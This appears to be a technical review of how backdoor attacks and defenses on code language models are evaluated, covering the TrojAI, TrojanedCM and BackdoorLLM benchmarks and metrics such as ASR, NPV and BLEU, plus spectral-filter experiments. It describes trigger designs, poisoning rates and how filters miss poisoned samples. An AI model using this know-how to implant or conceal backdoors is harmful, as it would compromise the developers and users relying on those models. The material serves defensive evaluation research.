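In an early language-model round of TrojAI, the testers inserted backdoors by fine-tuning models on fixed trigger phrases, such as "mercury laboratory thermometer". The models memorized the phrases so well that, given "mercury", they would complete the rest. This made the backdoors very easy to detect, but a detector that relied on this memorization would fail against triggers the model hadn't memorized. The testers later switched to backdoors that changed the meaning of an answer, for example by ending it with an advertisement for a fictional product.

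Reese and colleagues report that fine-tuning many models from one source also makes backdoors significantly easier to detect by weight analysis, since the developer can subtract the original weights and look at what changed. This doesn't work for models trained from different random starting points. Such models may also have their internal units in a different order, even if they compute the same thing, so the same position in two weight vectors may not correspond to the same unit.

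One TrojAI team handled the ordering problem by sorting the weights in each part of the network by size before comparing models. For small image networks trained from scratch on handwritten digits, sorting raised the AUC from 0.54 to 0.87. In a TrojAI round of image classifiers, it lowered the AUC for the ResNet models from 1.0 to 0.80. The team says its TrojAI models are typically fine-tuned from pretrained networks. That would explain the drop, because the weights' original positions would then carry useful information that sorting destroys.

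Every TrojanedCM model shares its base model with seven others, so a detector could benefit in the same way. That may be realistic, because people often publish models fine-tuned from a well-known base. But the results would not apply to a model whose origin the defender doesn't know.

Inaccurate models can also mislead a detector. TrojAI's testers had persistent trouble with detectors that flagged ordinary classification errors as backdoors. They tried to limit this by making their models as accurate as possible and excluding any below a set accuracy. This is hardly possible with Devign, because even the clean TrojanedCM models misclassify more than a third of the functions.

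TrojanedCM also lists only one model for each combination of base model and training data. An evaluator can compare a clean CodeBERT with a backdoored one, but cannot tell how much two clean CodeBERT models trained with different random seeds would differ. It is therefore hard to say whether a difference between the clean and backdoored models comes from the poisoning.

An evaluator could separate these possibilities by training several additional clean models from each base with different seeds, and some control models on data with harmless changes. In one set of controls, the dead code would appear in 2 to 5% of the functions but all labels would stay correct. In another, the same number of labels would change but no function would contain the trigger. If a detector also flagged the control models, it would be reacting to unusual training data rather than to a backdoor.

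Testing a detector on a base model or trigger it has never encountered is also useful. When Reese and colleagues ran TrojAI detectors from three image-classification rounds on models from the other rounds, some did well only in their own round. One team's third-round detectors did poorly on models from the second and fourth rounds, although the task was the same in all three. Another team's later detectors worked on models from more of the other rounds than its earlier ones did, so this weakness is not inevitable.

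### TrojAI's much larger collections

TrojAI had far more models for such checks. Its testers built 19,264, about half of them with backdoors, over a series of competitive rounds.

| Kind of model | Number |
|---|---|
| Language tasks such as sentiment classification and question answering | 6,882 |
| Image classification | 6,790 |
| Cybersecurity | 2,568 |
| Reinforcement learning | 1,912 |
| Object detection | 918 |
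| Large language models | 194 |

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) ran the evaluations. It released some models for training and kept others on its servers for testing. Teams submitted their detectors as sealed programs, so they could not inspect the test models or adjust a detector by hand during the test. The testers used a third set, the holdout models, to check whether a team had tuned its detector to the test set through repeated submissions. The testers saw signs that detectors were fitted too closely to the public training models, but no such signs for the test models.

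All of TrojanedCM's models and their labels are public, so a developer can tune a detector on the same models later used to test it.

The number of models in TrojAI varies greatly between rounds. The 2023 question-answering round has 240 test models. If half are clean and a detector raises no false alarms on them, the upper bound on its false-alarm rate is about 2.5%. The first round on large language models has only 12 test models, so the same assumptions give a bound of about 39%, which is higher than the bound for a single task in TrojanedCM. A likely reason for the small round is the resources that large language models require. They make up 1% of TrojAI's models but take up a quarter of its storage, and the largest have 9 billion parameters.

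Some TrojAI rounds tested repair instead of detection. For these, the testers combined the drop in ASR and the loss of ordinary performance into one score, called fidelity:

Fidelity = (ASR before − ASR after) / ASR before × (accuracy after / accuracy before)

For large language models, the score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, replaces accuracy. A repair that cuts the ASR from 100% to 20% and keeps 95% of the original performance has a fidelity of 0.8 × 0.95 = 0.76. The best result on the language-model leaderboard that Reese and colleagues reproduce was 0.52.

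A single fidelity score can obscure a failed repair. If a model scores 60% on MMLU and the repair removes the backdoor but leaves the model guessing among four answers, its fidelity is still 25/60, or about 0.42. An evaluator could calculate fidelity for TrojanedCM too, but should report the two parts of the score separately.

Reese and colleagues judge that trigger inversion was arguably the most successful approach over the whole program, especially as models grew. Weight analysis was faster and worked best on smaller models with a set of reference models for comparison. They consider traditional detection methods computationally infeasible for today's large language models.

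### How much of this covers code?

Most of TrojAI's cybersecurity models examine inputs such as PDF files, network traffic and compiled programs, but one round, NIST's *cyber-git-dec2024*, uses source code. Its models read a change to one file in a software project and predict what percentage of the added lines will still be there a month later, as a rough measure of code quality. The trigger makes low-quality code look high-quality, which could help a malicious insider avoid closer review.

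Each of the round's 180 models uses CodeLlama 7B, a language model for code with about 7 billion parameters. NIST left CodeLlama unchanged and used it only to turn each change into a long list of numbers. It then compressed the list to 256 values with a fixed random projection and trained a small seven-layer network on those values. Judging by its layer sizes, that network has about 44,000 weights, and the backdoor must be among them. Success in this round would therefore show that a detector can find a backdoor in a small network that scores code, but not that it can find one in CodeLlama itself or in a model that writes code.

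*BackdoorLLM* (2024), a benchmark for large language models, centers on a standard procedure for creating and evaluating backdoored models, whereas TrojAI and TrojanedCM provide finished models for defenders to examine. Its attacks include data poisoning, direct changes to the weights, manipulation of a model's internal activity while it runs, and misleading steps in its reasoning. The experiments use models such as Llama and Mistral.

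This makes BackdoorLLM better suited to measuring how well an attack works across models than to estimating a detector's false-alarm rate. According to Reese and colleagues, its experiments showed that even backdoors with a low success rate can greatly increase how often a model complies with harmful requests. An evaluator who discarded every model with a low success rate could therefore miss backdoors that matter. The example datasets that Reese and colleagues list contain general instructions, harmful requests and mathematical problems, but no programming tasks.

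TrojanedCM includes 18 backdoored models that write code, all built with the "exit" attack, which Hussain and colleagues call a proof of concept. In 2023 they planned to add more models and attacks. They also published their poisoning tools with the models, so others can extend the collection.

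## What do attack success rate and clean accuracy measure?

Attack success rate (ASR) and clean accuracy are both fractions, but researchers do not always count the same inputs when computing them, and a model with no backdoor can have a high ASR.

For a classifier, the basic measures are:

ASR = triggered inputs that receive the target output / all triggered inputs tested

Clean accuracy = inputs without a trigger that receive the correct label / all inputs without a trigger tested

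False-trigger rate = inputs without a trigger that receive the target output / all inputs without a trigger tested

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Which Factors Make Code LLMs More Vulnerable to Backdoor Attacks?*, write the ASR and the false-trigger rate as one formula for two sets of inputs:

Rate(D) = (number of inputs x in D for which M(x) = τ) / |D|

Here M is the backdoored model, τ the target output and |D| the number of inputs in the set D. The rate is the ASR if every input in D contains the trigger, and the false-trigger rate if none does. An attacker wants a low false-trigger rate because a backdoor that activates without its trigger is easier to notice. The false-trigger rate stayed under 0.2% for CodeT5 and under 0.1% for CodeT5+ when Wang and colleagues poisoned these code summarizers at rates below 1%.

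For classifiers, D should exclude inputs whose correct label is already the target. In defect detection, the target output is "non-defective", which is also the correct answer for every sound function. If an evaluator put triggers into sound functions, the ASR would count correct answers as successful attacks. *BITE* (2022), a study of backdoors in text classifiers, excludes inputs that already have the target label when computing the ASR. The false-trigger rate needs the same restriction, or a perfect defect detector would have a high one. Both rates are then computed over the vulnerable functions in the test set, the ASR with the trigger and the false-trigger rate without it.

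### What a model without a backdoor would score

*Semantic-Preserving Transformations as Mutation Operators* (2025) reports that 54% of the 27,318 functions in Devign are labeled "non-vulnerable". *Uncovering the Limits of Machine Learning for Automatic Vulnerability Detection* (2023) gives almost the same balance, with 45.6% vulnerable. We can use these shares to calculate how the four very simple detectors below would score. None of them has a backdoor, and the trigger doesn't affect their output.

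| Detector | Clean accuracy | False-trigger rate | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always answers "non-defective" | 54% | 100% | 100% |
| Always answers "defective" | 46% | 0% | 0% |
| Answers at random | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Is right 61% of the time in both classes | 61% | 39% | 39% |

An ASR on Devign is therefore hard to interpret without a baseline. In TrojanedCM, for example, the clean version of the 770-million-parameter CodeT5+ model has an accuracy of 60.83%, and the version with the dead-code backdoor has an ASR of 43.64%.

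If the model is equally accurate on both classes, then without a trigger it would correctly flag about 610 of 1,000 vulnerable functions and label about 390 safe. If the ASR is a share of all 1,000, the backdoored model labels 436 safe when the trigger is present, 46 more than without it. If no function changes from "safe" to "defective", the trigger has changed the answer for 46 of the 610 functions that the model had flagged correctly, or about 7.5%.

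The same calculation works for any attack. If b is the share of these functions that receive the target output anyway,

Corrected ASR = (ASR − b) / (1 − b).

With an ASR of 0.436 and b = 0.39, this gives 0.075.

The result depends heavily on the assumption about errors, which can't be checked because Hussain and colleagues report only overall accuracy. If the model recognizes only half of the sound functions, it must flag about 74% of the vulnerable ones to reach 60.83% overall. Then b is about 0.26, and the trigger raises the number of vulnerable functions called safe by 171 instead of 46. If the model recognizes 75% of the sound functions, it flags only 44% of the vulnerable ones, so it would call about 558 of the 1,000 safe without a trigger, more than the 436 it calls safe with one.

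Hussain and colleagues also do not state which functions they counted in the denominator of the ASR for TrojanedCM. The test set has 2,732 functions, of which about 1,260 should be vulnerable. If every model had been tested on the same 1,260 functions, any two ASRs would differ by a multiple of about 0.08 percentage points. Yet CodeT5-small and CodeT5-base have ASRs of 98.07% and 98.12% for the renaming attack, only 0.05 points apart. No single denominator up to 2,732 can produce all nine published ASRs for that attack.

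The denominator therefore probably varied from model to model, perhaps because Hussain and colleagues counted only the vulnerable functions that each model had flagged correctly before they added the trigger. If so, 43.64% needs no correction, and the trigger would have changed the answer for about 266 of the 610 functions, nearly six times as many as in the first calculation.

### Which baseline to use

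One possible baseline is the backdoored model's answers to the same functions without the trigger. The comparison shows the trigger's effect on this model, but some of that effect might not come from the poisoning, since an odd line of code or an unusual variable name can confuse a clean model too. The alternative is to give the triggered inputs to a clean model, which shows how much of the effect comes from the poisoning. But the two models may also differ by chance because they were trained separately.

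Shen, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Rethink the Evaluation for Attack Strength of Backdoor Attacks*, used a clean model to re-examine attacks on text classifiers. They define the attack success rate difference as

ASRD = |ASR(poisoned model) − ASR(clean model)|,

with both models tested on the same triggered inputs. For some attacks the correction is small. When the trigger was an inserted word, a clean sentiment classifier gave the target label on 8.9% of triggered inputs and the poisoned one on 100%. Another attack uses a writing style as its trigger and rewrites each sentence in, for example, the style of poetry. There the poisoned classifier gave the target label on 93.4% of inputs, but the clean one already did so on 79.5%. An evaluator who looked only at the poisoned models would have judged these two attacks to be almost equally strong.

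Shen and colleagues found two reasons for the high baseline. Some rewritten sentences were so unlike the training data that the classifier mislabeled them, and others had changed in meaning, so the target label was now correct. Changes in meaning should rarely be a problem for code, because adding dead code and renaming variables consistently leave a program's behavior unchanged. Unfamiliar inputs could be, especially in attacks such as AFRAIDOOR, whose tailored variable names might also mislead a clean defect detector.

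The ASRD also has two weaknesses. It is an absolute value, so it would indicate a successful attack even if the clean model gave the target output more often than the poisoned one. It must also be small when the baseline is high, however well the trigger works on the remaining inputs. In the poetry example, the ASRD is 13.9 points, but the corrected ASR is about 68%.

Summarization largely avoids the problem. The attacker's target is usually a whole sentence, and Wang and colleagues point out that a clean model is very unlikely to produce it by chance. Even a low ASR is therefore good evidence of a backdoor. When they hid 20 poisoned samples with a fixed trigger among 454,451, CodeT5 gave the attacker's sentence on 216 of 10,000 triggered inputs (2.16%). This is a weak attack, but it is clearer evidence of a backdoor than an uncorrected ASR of 43.64% on Devign.

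### Why a small drop in clean accuracy can mean little

Researchers often cite a small drop in clean accuracy as evidence that an attack is hard to notice or that a defense does no harm. On Devign, accuracy has little room to fall. The clean CodeBERT model in TrojanedCM scores 63.3%, while a detector that always answers "non-defective" scores 54%. A defense that destroyed everything CodeBERT had learned about defects could therefore lower accuracy by only 9.3 points. The dead-code version scores 60.5%, a drop of 2.8 points, which is 30% of the clean model's advantage over constant guessing.

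Devign's nearly even balance comes from how it was built. According to Lu and colleagues, its functions were taken from security-related commits in two C projects, QEMU and the video software FFmpeg. Accuracy is even less informative on datasets with a smaller share of vulnerable functions. In the merged dataset of *VulValidate* (2026), 97.04% of the functions are non-vulnerable. CodeT5 has an accuracy of 96.25% there, lower than if it always answered "non-vulnerable", and it finds 39.66% of the vulnerable functions. LineVul, another detector, is slightly more accurate at 96.54% but finds only 16.88% of them.

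On such a dataset, a defense could raise a detector's accuracy by stopping it from finding any vulnerabilities. The ASR baselines would also be very high, since even without a trigger, CodeT5 classifies about 60% of the vulnerable functions as safe, and LineVul about 83%. Reporting accuracy separately for vulnerable and sound functions would show both problems. This requires no extra experiment, because the error rate on vulnerable functions is also the false-trigger rate.

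### BLEU and the poisoned test set

For summaries, clean performance is usually a BLEU score. The reference text is normally the comment that a programmer wrote for the function, and the formula is:

BLEU = 100 × min(1, e^(1 − r/c)) × (p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄)^(1/4)

Here p₁ is the share of single words in the model's summary that also occur in the reference, p₂ is the same share for two-word sequences, and so on up to p₄ for four-word sequences. The factor with r (the length of the reference) and c (the length of the summary) lowers the score of summaries shorter than the reference.

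For example, if the reference is "returns the user name" and the model writes "returns the user id", then p₁ = 3/4, p₂ = 2/3, p₃ = 1/2 and p₄ = 0. The product is zero, although the summary is nearly right. Researchers often use smoothed versions to avoid such zeros. Even with smoothing, a correct summary that uses different words from the reference scores poorly, and typical scores are low. The clean models of Wang and colleagues, for instance, score between 18.3 and 19.3.

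A pilot experiment by Le and colleagues shows how much the choice of test set matters. Their clean CodeBERT summarizer had a BLEU score of 17.50. They also trained nine poisoned models, using three kinds of trigger at poisoning rates of 1, 5 and 10%, and every attack had an ASR of 100%. On clean test data, the poisoned models' BLEU scores stayed close to that of the clean model. The lowest was 16.89, for the fixed trigger at 5%, so a developer who monitored only this score would have had no reason to suspect a backdoor.

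Le and colleagues also tested the models on data poisoned at the same rate as the training data. The results below are for the grammar-based trigger.

| Poisoning rate | BLEU on clean test set | BLEU on poisoned test set | Expected from the mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 17.12 | 18.00 | 18.33 |
| 5% | 17.25 | 21.51 | 21.63 |
| 10% | 17.31 | 25.55 | 25.75 |

At 10%, the score is 46% higher than the clean model's, although the model has not become any better at summarizing. In the poisoned test samples, the attacker's sentence has replaced the programmer's comment as the reference. The backdoored model reproduces that sentence word for word and gets full marks. If B is the score on ordinary samples and q is the share of poisoned ones, an average over all samples should be about

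(1 − q) × B + q × 100.

The last column of the table uses this formula with B = 17.50, and it comes close to the measured scores.

The artifact also makes a successful defense look as if it badly damaged the model. If a defense removed the backdoor completely and the model went back to describing the code, its summaries would no longer match the attacker's sentence. At a 10% poisoning rate, its score on the poisoned test set would fall from 25.55 to roughly 0.9 × 17.5 = 15.75. Evaluations should therefore always measure clean performance on test data without poisoned samples.

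Given this artifact, Le and colleagues suggest that a developer could take scores far above published results as a sign of heavy poisoning. The scores rise only if the attacker has poisoned the developer's test data too, and the gain is small at low poisoning rates. At 1% it was half a BLEU point, which ordinary variation between models could easily hide.

### How much of a difference is chance?

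A test set is a sample, so every rate measured on it has some uncertainty. For a rate p measured on n inputs, an approximate 95% confidence interval is

p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n).

The clean CodeT5+ 770m model's accuracy of 60.83% on Devign's 2,732 test functions has a 95% margin of sampling error of about ±1.8 points. The version with the dead-code backdoor scored 61.24%, but the gap is only 11 functions and is not evidence that the poisoning helped. Because both models are tested on the same functions, a more sensitive comparison would count only the functions that one model classifies correctly and the other doesn't. That requires each model's individual predictions.

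The uncertainty is much larger when few test inputs contain the trigger. After applying the spectral method to data with a fixed trigger, Le and colleagues report success rates of 28.07%, 42.11% and 98.25% in different settings. These equal 16/57, 24/57 and 56/57, which suggests they tested only 57 triggered inputs. If so, the interval for 28.07% is about 16% to 40%.

A confidence interval of this kind covers only the variation from the choice of test inputs. Retraining with a different random seed might produce a stronger or weaker backdoor. Results from Wang and colleagues suggest that this variation can be large. They put 20 poisoned samples with grammar-based triggers into datasets of different sizes and trained CodeT5 on each. The ASR was about 10% with 250,000 training samples but 51.8% with 300,000. More clean data should, if anything, weaken a backdoor, so chance differences between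 training runs are a likely cause.

The variation is probably greatest when only a few samples are poisoned. In nearly all of their experiments with a training set of 10,000, the ASR rose from zero to over 80% as the number of poisoned samples increased from three to nine. In that range, a defense that removed a handful of samples could appear either useless or perfect.

ASR also depends on ordinary training settings. Wang and colleagues trained CodeT5+ on data with five poisoned samples that shared a fixed trigger. The ASR was over 90% after four passes through the data, but only about 25% after ten. They suspect that the model had begun to memorize the poisoned samples whole instead of learning the trigger. If a defense involves further training, the additional passes alone may cause some of the drop in ASR. An evaluator can check this by training a second copy of the backdoored model for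 the same number of passes without the defense.

Reporting the mean and range of results from several training runs for each setting would show readers how much of a difference to attribute to chance. A single interval over the pooled test inputs from five runs would not show this, because it treats one model's answers as independent of each other.

### Why attack and utility belong together

A defense can lower a model's ASR by ruining the model. Ruining a summarizer almost inevitably lowers its ASR, because a model that produces nonsense will not produce the attacker's sentence.

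A loss of general ability may also explain PLBART's low ASR in the study by Wang and colleagues. They increased the batch size, the number of samples the model processes before each weight update, from 1 to 32. At a 0.1% poisoning rate, the ASR averaged over all models and triggers fell from above 80% to below 5%, and they recommend larger batches as a precaution. For CodeT5 and CodeT5+ this looks like a real benefit, because their BLEU scores stayed above 17. But PLBART's score fell to 2.7, from 18.3 for the clean model at a batch size of 1. PLBART could then barely summarize code, so its low ASR is weak evidence that large batches prevent backdoors.

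Damage to a classifier can raise or lower the ASR, depending on how the model fails. A damaged defect detector that tends to predict "non-defective" will have a high ASR, and one that tends to predict "defective" will have a low one. Suppose a defense lowers the ASR of a detector trained on Devign to 19%, but the detector's accuracy is then 56%, about two points above constant guessing. The defense may have weakened the backdoor. But a detector that ignored the trigger and flagged 81% of vulnerable functions and 65% of sound ones would produce the same two figures. The false-trigger rate after the defense would help distinguish these explanations. If it were also near 19%, the trigger would no longer be making a difference, and the low ASR would mostly reflect a detector that flags most functions.

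A useful report on a defense gives the ASR, false-trigger rate and clean performance before and after the defense, for the same model and test inputs. For classifiers, clean performance should include the accuracy for each class and the score for always guessing the larger class.

Research on code generation also reports attack success and utility side by side. *Poison with Style*, which uses the programmer's coding style as the trigger, reports that poisoned models wrote code with a certain vulnerability in 95% of cases when the trigger style was present. On two standard programming benchmarks, the poisoned models lost less than 5% in pass@1, the share of tasks that a model solves at the first attempt. Unlike a fixed sentence about loading from a disk, insecure code is something that clean models also write, so the evaluator has to compare the 95% with how often a clean model introduces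 the same vulnerability when given the same prompts.

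## Does finding poisoned samples mean the backdoor is gone?

A training-data filter can find most of the poisoned samples and still fail to stop the attack, because the samples it misses may be enough to implant the backdoor. Yang and colleagues poisoned 15,000 of 300,000 Python functions (5%) to attack code summarization. The spectral method found an average of 94.71% of the functions with the fixed dead-code trigger across three settings, which left about 794 in the training data. Far fewer may be enough. *Backdoors in Code Summarizers How Bad Is It* reports that 20 poisoned samples out of 454,451 implanted a backdoor, and that a common defense removed none of them.

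However, a defense can miss some poisoned samples and still almost eliminate the backdoor. *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks* (Tran, Li and Mądry, 2018) introduced the spectral method for image classifiers. In one experiment, the method missed 57 of 250 poisoned images (23%). A network retrained on the filtered data gave the target output on 2.0% of triggered images, compared with 74.2% before filtering and 1.2% for a network trained on clean data.

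### What the detection metrics count

The table applies four common metrics to the example of the 15,000 poisoned functions. In that test, Yang and colleagues removed exactly as many functions as they had poisoned, so the number of clean functions removed equals the number of poisoned functions missed.

| Metric | Definition | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | Poisoned samples removed / all poisoned samples | 14,206 / 15,000 = 94.7% |
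| False positive rate | Clean samples removed / all clean samples | 794 / 285,000 = 0.28% |
| False discovery rate | Clean samples removed / all samples removed | 794 / 15,000 = 5.3% |
| Negative predictive value (NPV) | Clean samples kept / all samples kept | 284,206 / 285,000 = 99.72% |

The false positive rate and the false discovery rate are easy to confuse because they have the same numerator. Le and colleagues report a "false positive rate" but divide by the number of flagged samples, which makes it a false discovery rate. One of their filters removed 15% of a dataset with a 5% poisoning rate and had an NPV of 99.83%. These figures imply that about 68% of the samples it removed were clean (the false discovery rate), but that it removed only about 11% of all clean samples (the false positive rate).

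Published numbers do not always match their stated definitions. In their user study, Yang and colleagues define the false positive rate as the share of normal samples that a participant wrongly marked. Two participants each found one of the functions with adaptive triggers, and their false positive rates were 95.00% and 95.65%. By that definition, each would have marked nearly every clean function as poisoned. The figures make more sense as false discovery rates, which would mean that 19 of the 20 functions one participant marked, and 22 of the 23 the other marked, were clean.

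Their "detection success rate" has a similar problem. The printed formula divides by the number of samples removed, so if the defender removes 1.5 times as many samples as the attacker poisoned, the result can't exceed 67%. The published figures reach 99%, so they must be recall.

Recall is often the main evidence that a filter works. *BadCS* (2023), which presents an attack on code search, uses recall and the false positive rate to judge two defenses. The spectral method's recall was at most 28.85% on GraphCodeBERT, a small code model, so it missed most of the poisoned samples. The other defense, which looks for tokens that strongly affect a sample's internal representation, found between 71.42% and 100% of the samples with certain single-token triggers. *BadCS* calls it effective against such triggers, although at the lower end of that range more than a quarter of the poisoned samples remain.

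### Retraining the model to find out

Yang and colleagues introduced the attack success rate under defense (ASR-D) to measure what happens to the attack itself. The evaluator takes four steps:

1. Train a model on the suspect data, use it to score every sample, and remove the most suspicious ones.
2. Train a new model on the remaining data.
3. Apply the filter to the test inputs as well, and withhold any that it flags.
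4. Run the new model on the other test inputs and count the triggered ones that still produce the target output.

The formula is:

ASR-D = triggered inputs that pass the filter and produce the target output / all triggered inputs

This combines two layers of protection. If the filter stops a share d of the triggered test inputs, and the attack succeeds on a share s of those that pass, then

ASR-D = (1 − d) × s.

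An ASR-D of 8% could mean that the filter stopped 92% of the triggered inputs and the new model's backdoor worked on all the rest, or that the filter stopped none of them and the backdoor had almost disappeared.

Yang and colleagues' low attack success rates under defense (ASR-D) seem to come from the filter stopping triggered test inputs rather than from a weaker backdoor. With the fixed trigger, the ASR-D for code summarization was 8.27% for CodeBERT, 8.28% for PLBART and 8.13% for CodeT5. For method name prediction, it was 12.76% for both CodeBERT and CodeT5. Filtering the training data is unlikely to weaken the backdoor by the same amount in models with different architectures. But the filter used CodeBERT's representations throughout, so it probably stopped the same test inputs for every model. The simplest explanation is that almost every triggered input that passed the filter still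 activated the backdoor.

If so, cleaning the training data achieved little, and anyone who used the retrained model without the input filter would be exposed to a working backdoor. Keeping the filter would also be awkward. The spectral method ranks samples against each other, so the defender would have to collect a batch of inputs and decide how many to reject.

An evaluator can separate the two effects by also reporting the retrained model's ordinary ASR, measured on all triggered inputs without a filter.

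### Searching for better filter settings

Le and colleagues ran the largest test of this kind for code, asking whether earlier researchers had simply used the spectral method with poor settings. The method represents each training sample as a vector of a model's internal values, subtracts the average vector, and finds the direction in which the vectors vary most. It then removes the samples that lie farthest along that direction, on the assumption that poisoned samples stand out there.

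For sample i with vector h_i, average vector h̄ and direction v, the score is

score_i = ((h_i − h̄) · v)².

Le and colleagues varied three settings:

- the number of directions, k (1, 2, 3, 10, 15, 20 or 50)
- the model that supplies the vectors (CodeBERT or CodeT5)
- the share of the data to remove (10% or 15%).

This gives 7 × 2 × 2 = 28 configurations. They tested each one on code summarization against fixed, grammar-based and adaptive triggers at poisoning rates of 1, 5 and 10%, for 252 experiments in total. These took 1,260 hours on Nvidia A100 processors, or about five hours each.

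The baseline was the usual setting from earlier work, with k = 10 and a removal share of 1.5 times the poisoning rate. At poisoning rates of 1% and 5%, this means removing 1.5% and 7.5% of the data, but Le and colleagues tested only 10% and 15% because a defender would not know the poisoning rate. It is therefore unclear whether the baseline exactly matches the earlier studies at the two lower rates.

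Each cell in the next table gives the ASR-D for the usual setting, followed by the lowest ASR-D among the configurations tested.

| Trigger | 1% poisoned | 5% poisoned | 10% poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 0% → 0% | 98.25% → 28.07% | 100% → 42.11% |
| Grammar-based | 0% → 0% | 100% → 4.29% | 100% → 99.02% |
| Adaptive | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% | 38.95% → 13.68% |

Le and colleagues report that the usual setting was not optimal in six of the nine cases, and that the best setting lowered the ASR-D by an average of 41.67 percentage points in those six. But the ASR-D fell in only five cases. The five reductions total 250.03 points, which gives 41.67 when divided by six, so the average must include a case with no reduction. One of the five reductions is also tiny, from 100% to 99.02%, but the other four are large enough to show that the choice of settings can matter a great deal.

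The best settings had little effect on performance on clean test data, with BLEU scores within about one point of the original model's.

These results conflict with those of Yang and colleagues for the same task and 5% poisoning rate. Their ASR-D for CodeBERT was 8.27% for the fixed trigger, 10.35% for the grammar-based one and 96.35% for the adaptive one. The usual setting in the table shows the opposite pattern.

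Different denominators could explain part of this. In a revised version of their paper, Le and colleagues divide by the number of triggered inputs that remain after filtering, which gives s instead of (1 − d) × s, but the result tables are unchanged. If the published figures are really values of s, the two studies may agree on the dead-code triggers, since 8% of all triggered inputs could be nearly 100% of those that passed. This would not explain the results for the adaptive trigger, because an attack that succeeds on 96% of all triggered inputs cannot have a success rate of zero on those that pass the filter.

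### The best setting is known only afterwards

Le and colleagues found the best setting in each case by comparing the ASR-Ds of all the configurations. A defender can't do this, because measuring ASR-D requires inputs that contain the trigger, and someone who knew the trigger could search the training data for it directly. The drop from 100% to 4.29% therefore shows that a good setting existed, but not that a defender would have picked it.

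Choosing the lowest of 28 results also favors lucky ones. If every configuration had the same 10% chance of producing a model in which the backdoor failed, and the outcomes were independent, the chance of getting at least one such model among 28 would be 1 − 0.9^28, or about 95%. The usual setting, tried only once, would have a 10% chance. The real outcomes are not independent, and some settings probably are better, but selection may explain part of the gap between "usual" and "best".

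The study also suggests a rule that a defender could apply without knowing the trigger. At a 1% poisoning rate, using 15 or more directions mostly reduced the ASR-D to zero, while using fewer than 10 mostly left it at 100%. At higher rates, fewer directions worked better. The average results under this rule were much worse than the best cases. With three directions at a 5% rate, the average ASR-D was 38.62% using CodeT5's vectors and 57.64% using CodeBERT's. With two directions at a 10% rate, the averages were 71.2% and 73.6%.

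These averages are a better guide to what a defender could expect, but they are still somewhat optimistic because the rule comes from the same experiments. The defender would also need to know roughly how much of the data is poisoned. Which model works better depends on the trigger, with CodeBERT's vectors doing better against the dead-code triggers and CodeT5's against the adaptive one.

### Can NPV replace retraining?

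Retraining a model for every setting takes a lot of compute, so a metric that predicts ASR-D without retraining would be useful. Le and colleagues compared three candidates using Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 if two measures put the settings in the same order, −1 if the orders are opposite, and about 0 if they are unrelated. The table gives the correlations of recall and NPV with 1 − ASR-D, so a positive value means that the metric tends to be higher in settings where the attack succeeds less often.

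| Experiments | Recall | NPV |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.311 | 0.761 |
| 1% poisoned | 0.863 | 0.871 |
| 5% poisoned | −0.045 | 0.569 |
| 10% poisoned | 0.010 | 0.568 |

The false discovery rate did worst, with an overall correlation of 0.169. Le and colleagues conclude that researchers should use NPV instead of recall to estimate how well a defense works.

NPV and recall are closely related, though. Let e be the poisoning rate, R the recall and r the share of the data that the filter removes. The filter misses a fraction 1 − R of the poisoned samples, so the poison that remains makes up e(1 − R) of the original dataset. All the remaining samples make up 1 − r of it. Therefore

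NPV = 1 − e(1 − R) / (1 − r).

The last term is the poisoning rate of the filtered data. It is worth measuring because the new model learns from what remains. It can also reveal when a filter would increase the poisoning rate. When Yang and colleagues applied Activation Clustering to summarization data with a 5% poisoning rate and the fixed trigger, the smaller of the two clusters contained 45.58% of the samples, none of them poisoned. Discarding that cluster would have raised the poisoning rate to 0.05 / 0.5442, or 9.2%.

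But the formula also contains e, which makes the overall correlation of 0.761 hard to interpret. Suppose a filter always removes 10% of the data and finds 80% of the poison. Its NPV is 99.78% at a 1% poisoning rate, 98.89% at 5% and 97.78% at 10%, although its ability to recognize poisoned samples has not changed.

In these experiments, the attacks at a 1% poisoning rate were also the easiest to stop. Even a filter with constant recall would therefore have an NPV that correlated with success across the three rates. A fair comparison would include the poisoning rate alone as a predictor and measure how much predictive power NPV adds.

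Comparing settings at a single poisoning rate avoids this problem, but then NPV should have almost no advantage over recall. With e and r fixed, NPV rises whenever recall rises, so the two metrics rank the settings in the same order. Combining the 10% and 15% removal shares changes little. The metrics can rank two settings differently only if the one that removes 15% misses between 94.4% and 100% as many poisoned samples as the one that removes 10%. In those cases, NPV ranks the 10% setting higher. ASR-D averaged 24.45 points lower in the 15% settings, so these differences should tend to make NPV a worse predictor than recall.

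At a 1% poisoning rate, the correlations are nearly equal, as expected. At 5%, they are −0.045 and 0.569. Any three sets of rankings put a limit on each other's correlations, and for these two values to hold, the correlation between recall and NPV can be at most

(−0.045 × 0.569) + √((1 − 0.045²)(1 − 0.569²)) ≈ 0.80.

Given the formula for NPV, the value should be close to 1 unless the recalls are very close together. The link between NPV and recall could be weaker if the triggers actually poisoned different numbers of samples, for example because some functions had no variables to rename, but Le and colleagues describe the rates as equal. One of the calculations could also be wrong. Because the discrepancy remains unexplained, NPV's apparent advantage at a fixed poisoning rate is weak evidence for choosing it over recall.

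### The same amount of poison, different outcomes

Even a correct count of the remaining poisoned samples is not enough to tell whether the attack works. Le and colleagues report the following NPVs for the best settings at a 5% poisoning rate and 15% removal. The recalls come from the formula above.

| Trigger | NPV | Poisoning rate after filtering | Recall | ASR-D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive | 99.67% | 0.33% | 94.4% | 0% |
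| Grammar-based | 99.69% | 0.31% | 94.7% | 4.29% |
| Fixed | 99.83% | 0.17% | 97.1% | 28.07% |

Both metrics rank the three cases in the wrong order. The filter left about half as much poison with the fixed trigger as with the adaptive one, yet only the fixed trigger still worked often. Le and colleagues suggest that an adaptive trigger needs more poisoned samples to succeed. This is plausible because an adaptive trigger's content varies from function to function, while a fixed trigger shows the model the same pattern every time. A threshold such as "NPV above 99.7%" would therefore correspond to different attack success rates for different triggers.

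Which samples remain may also matter. A filter removes the clearest outliers first, so the poisoned samples it misses may implant the backdoor less effectively than the same number chosen at random. This could help explain why Tran and colleagues saw no backdoor when 57 poisoned images remained.

In a later experiment, Le and colleagues used Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B, a decoder-only code model, at a 1% poisoning rate and compared k = 10 with k = 50. They acknowledge that they chose the "optimized" settings assuming the attack configuration was known.

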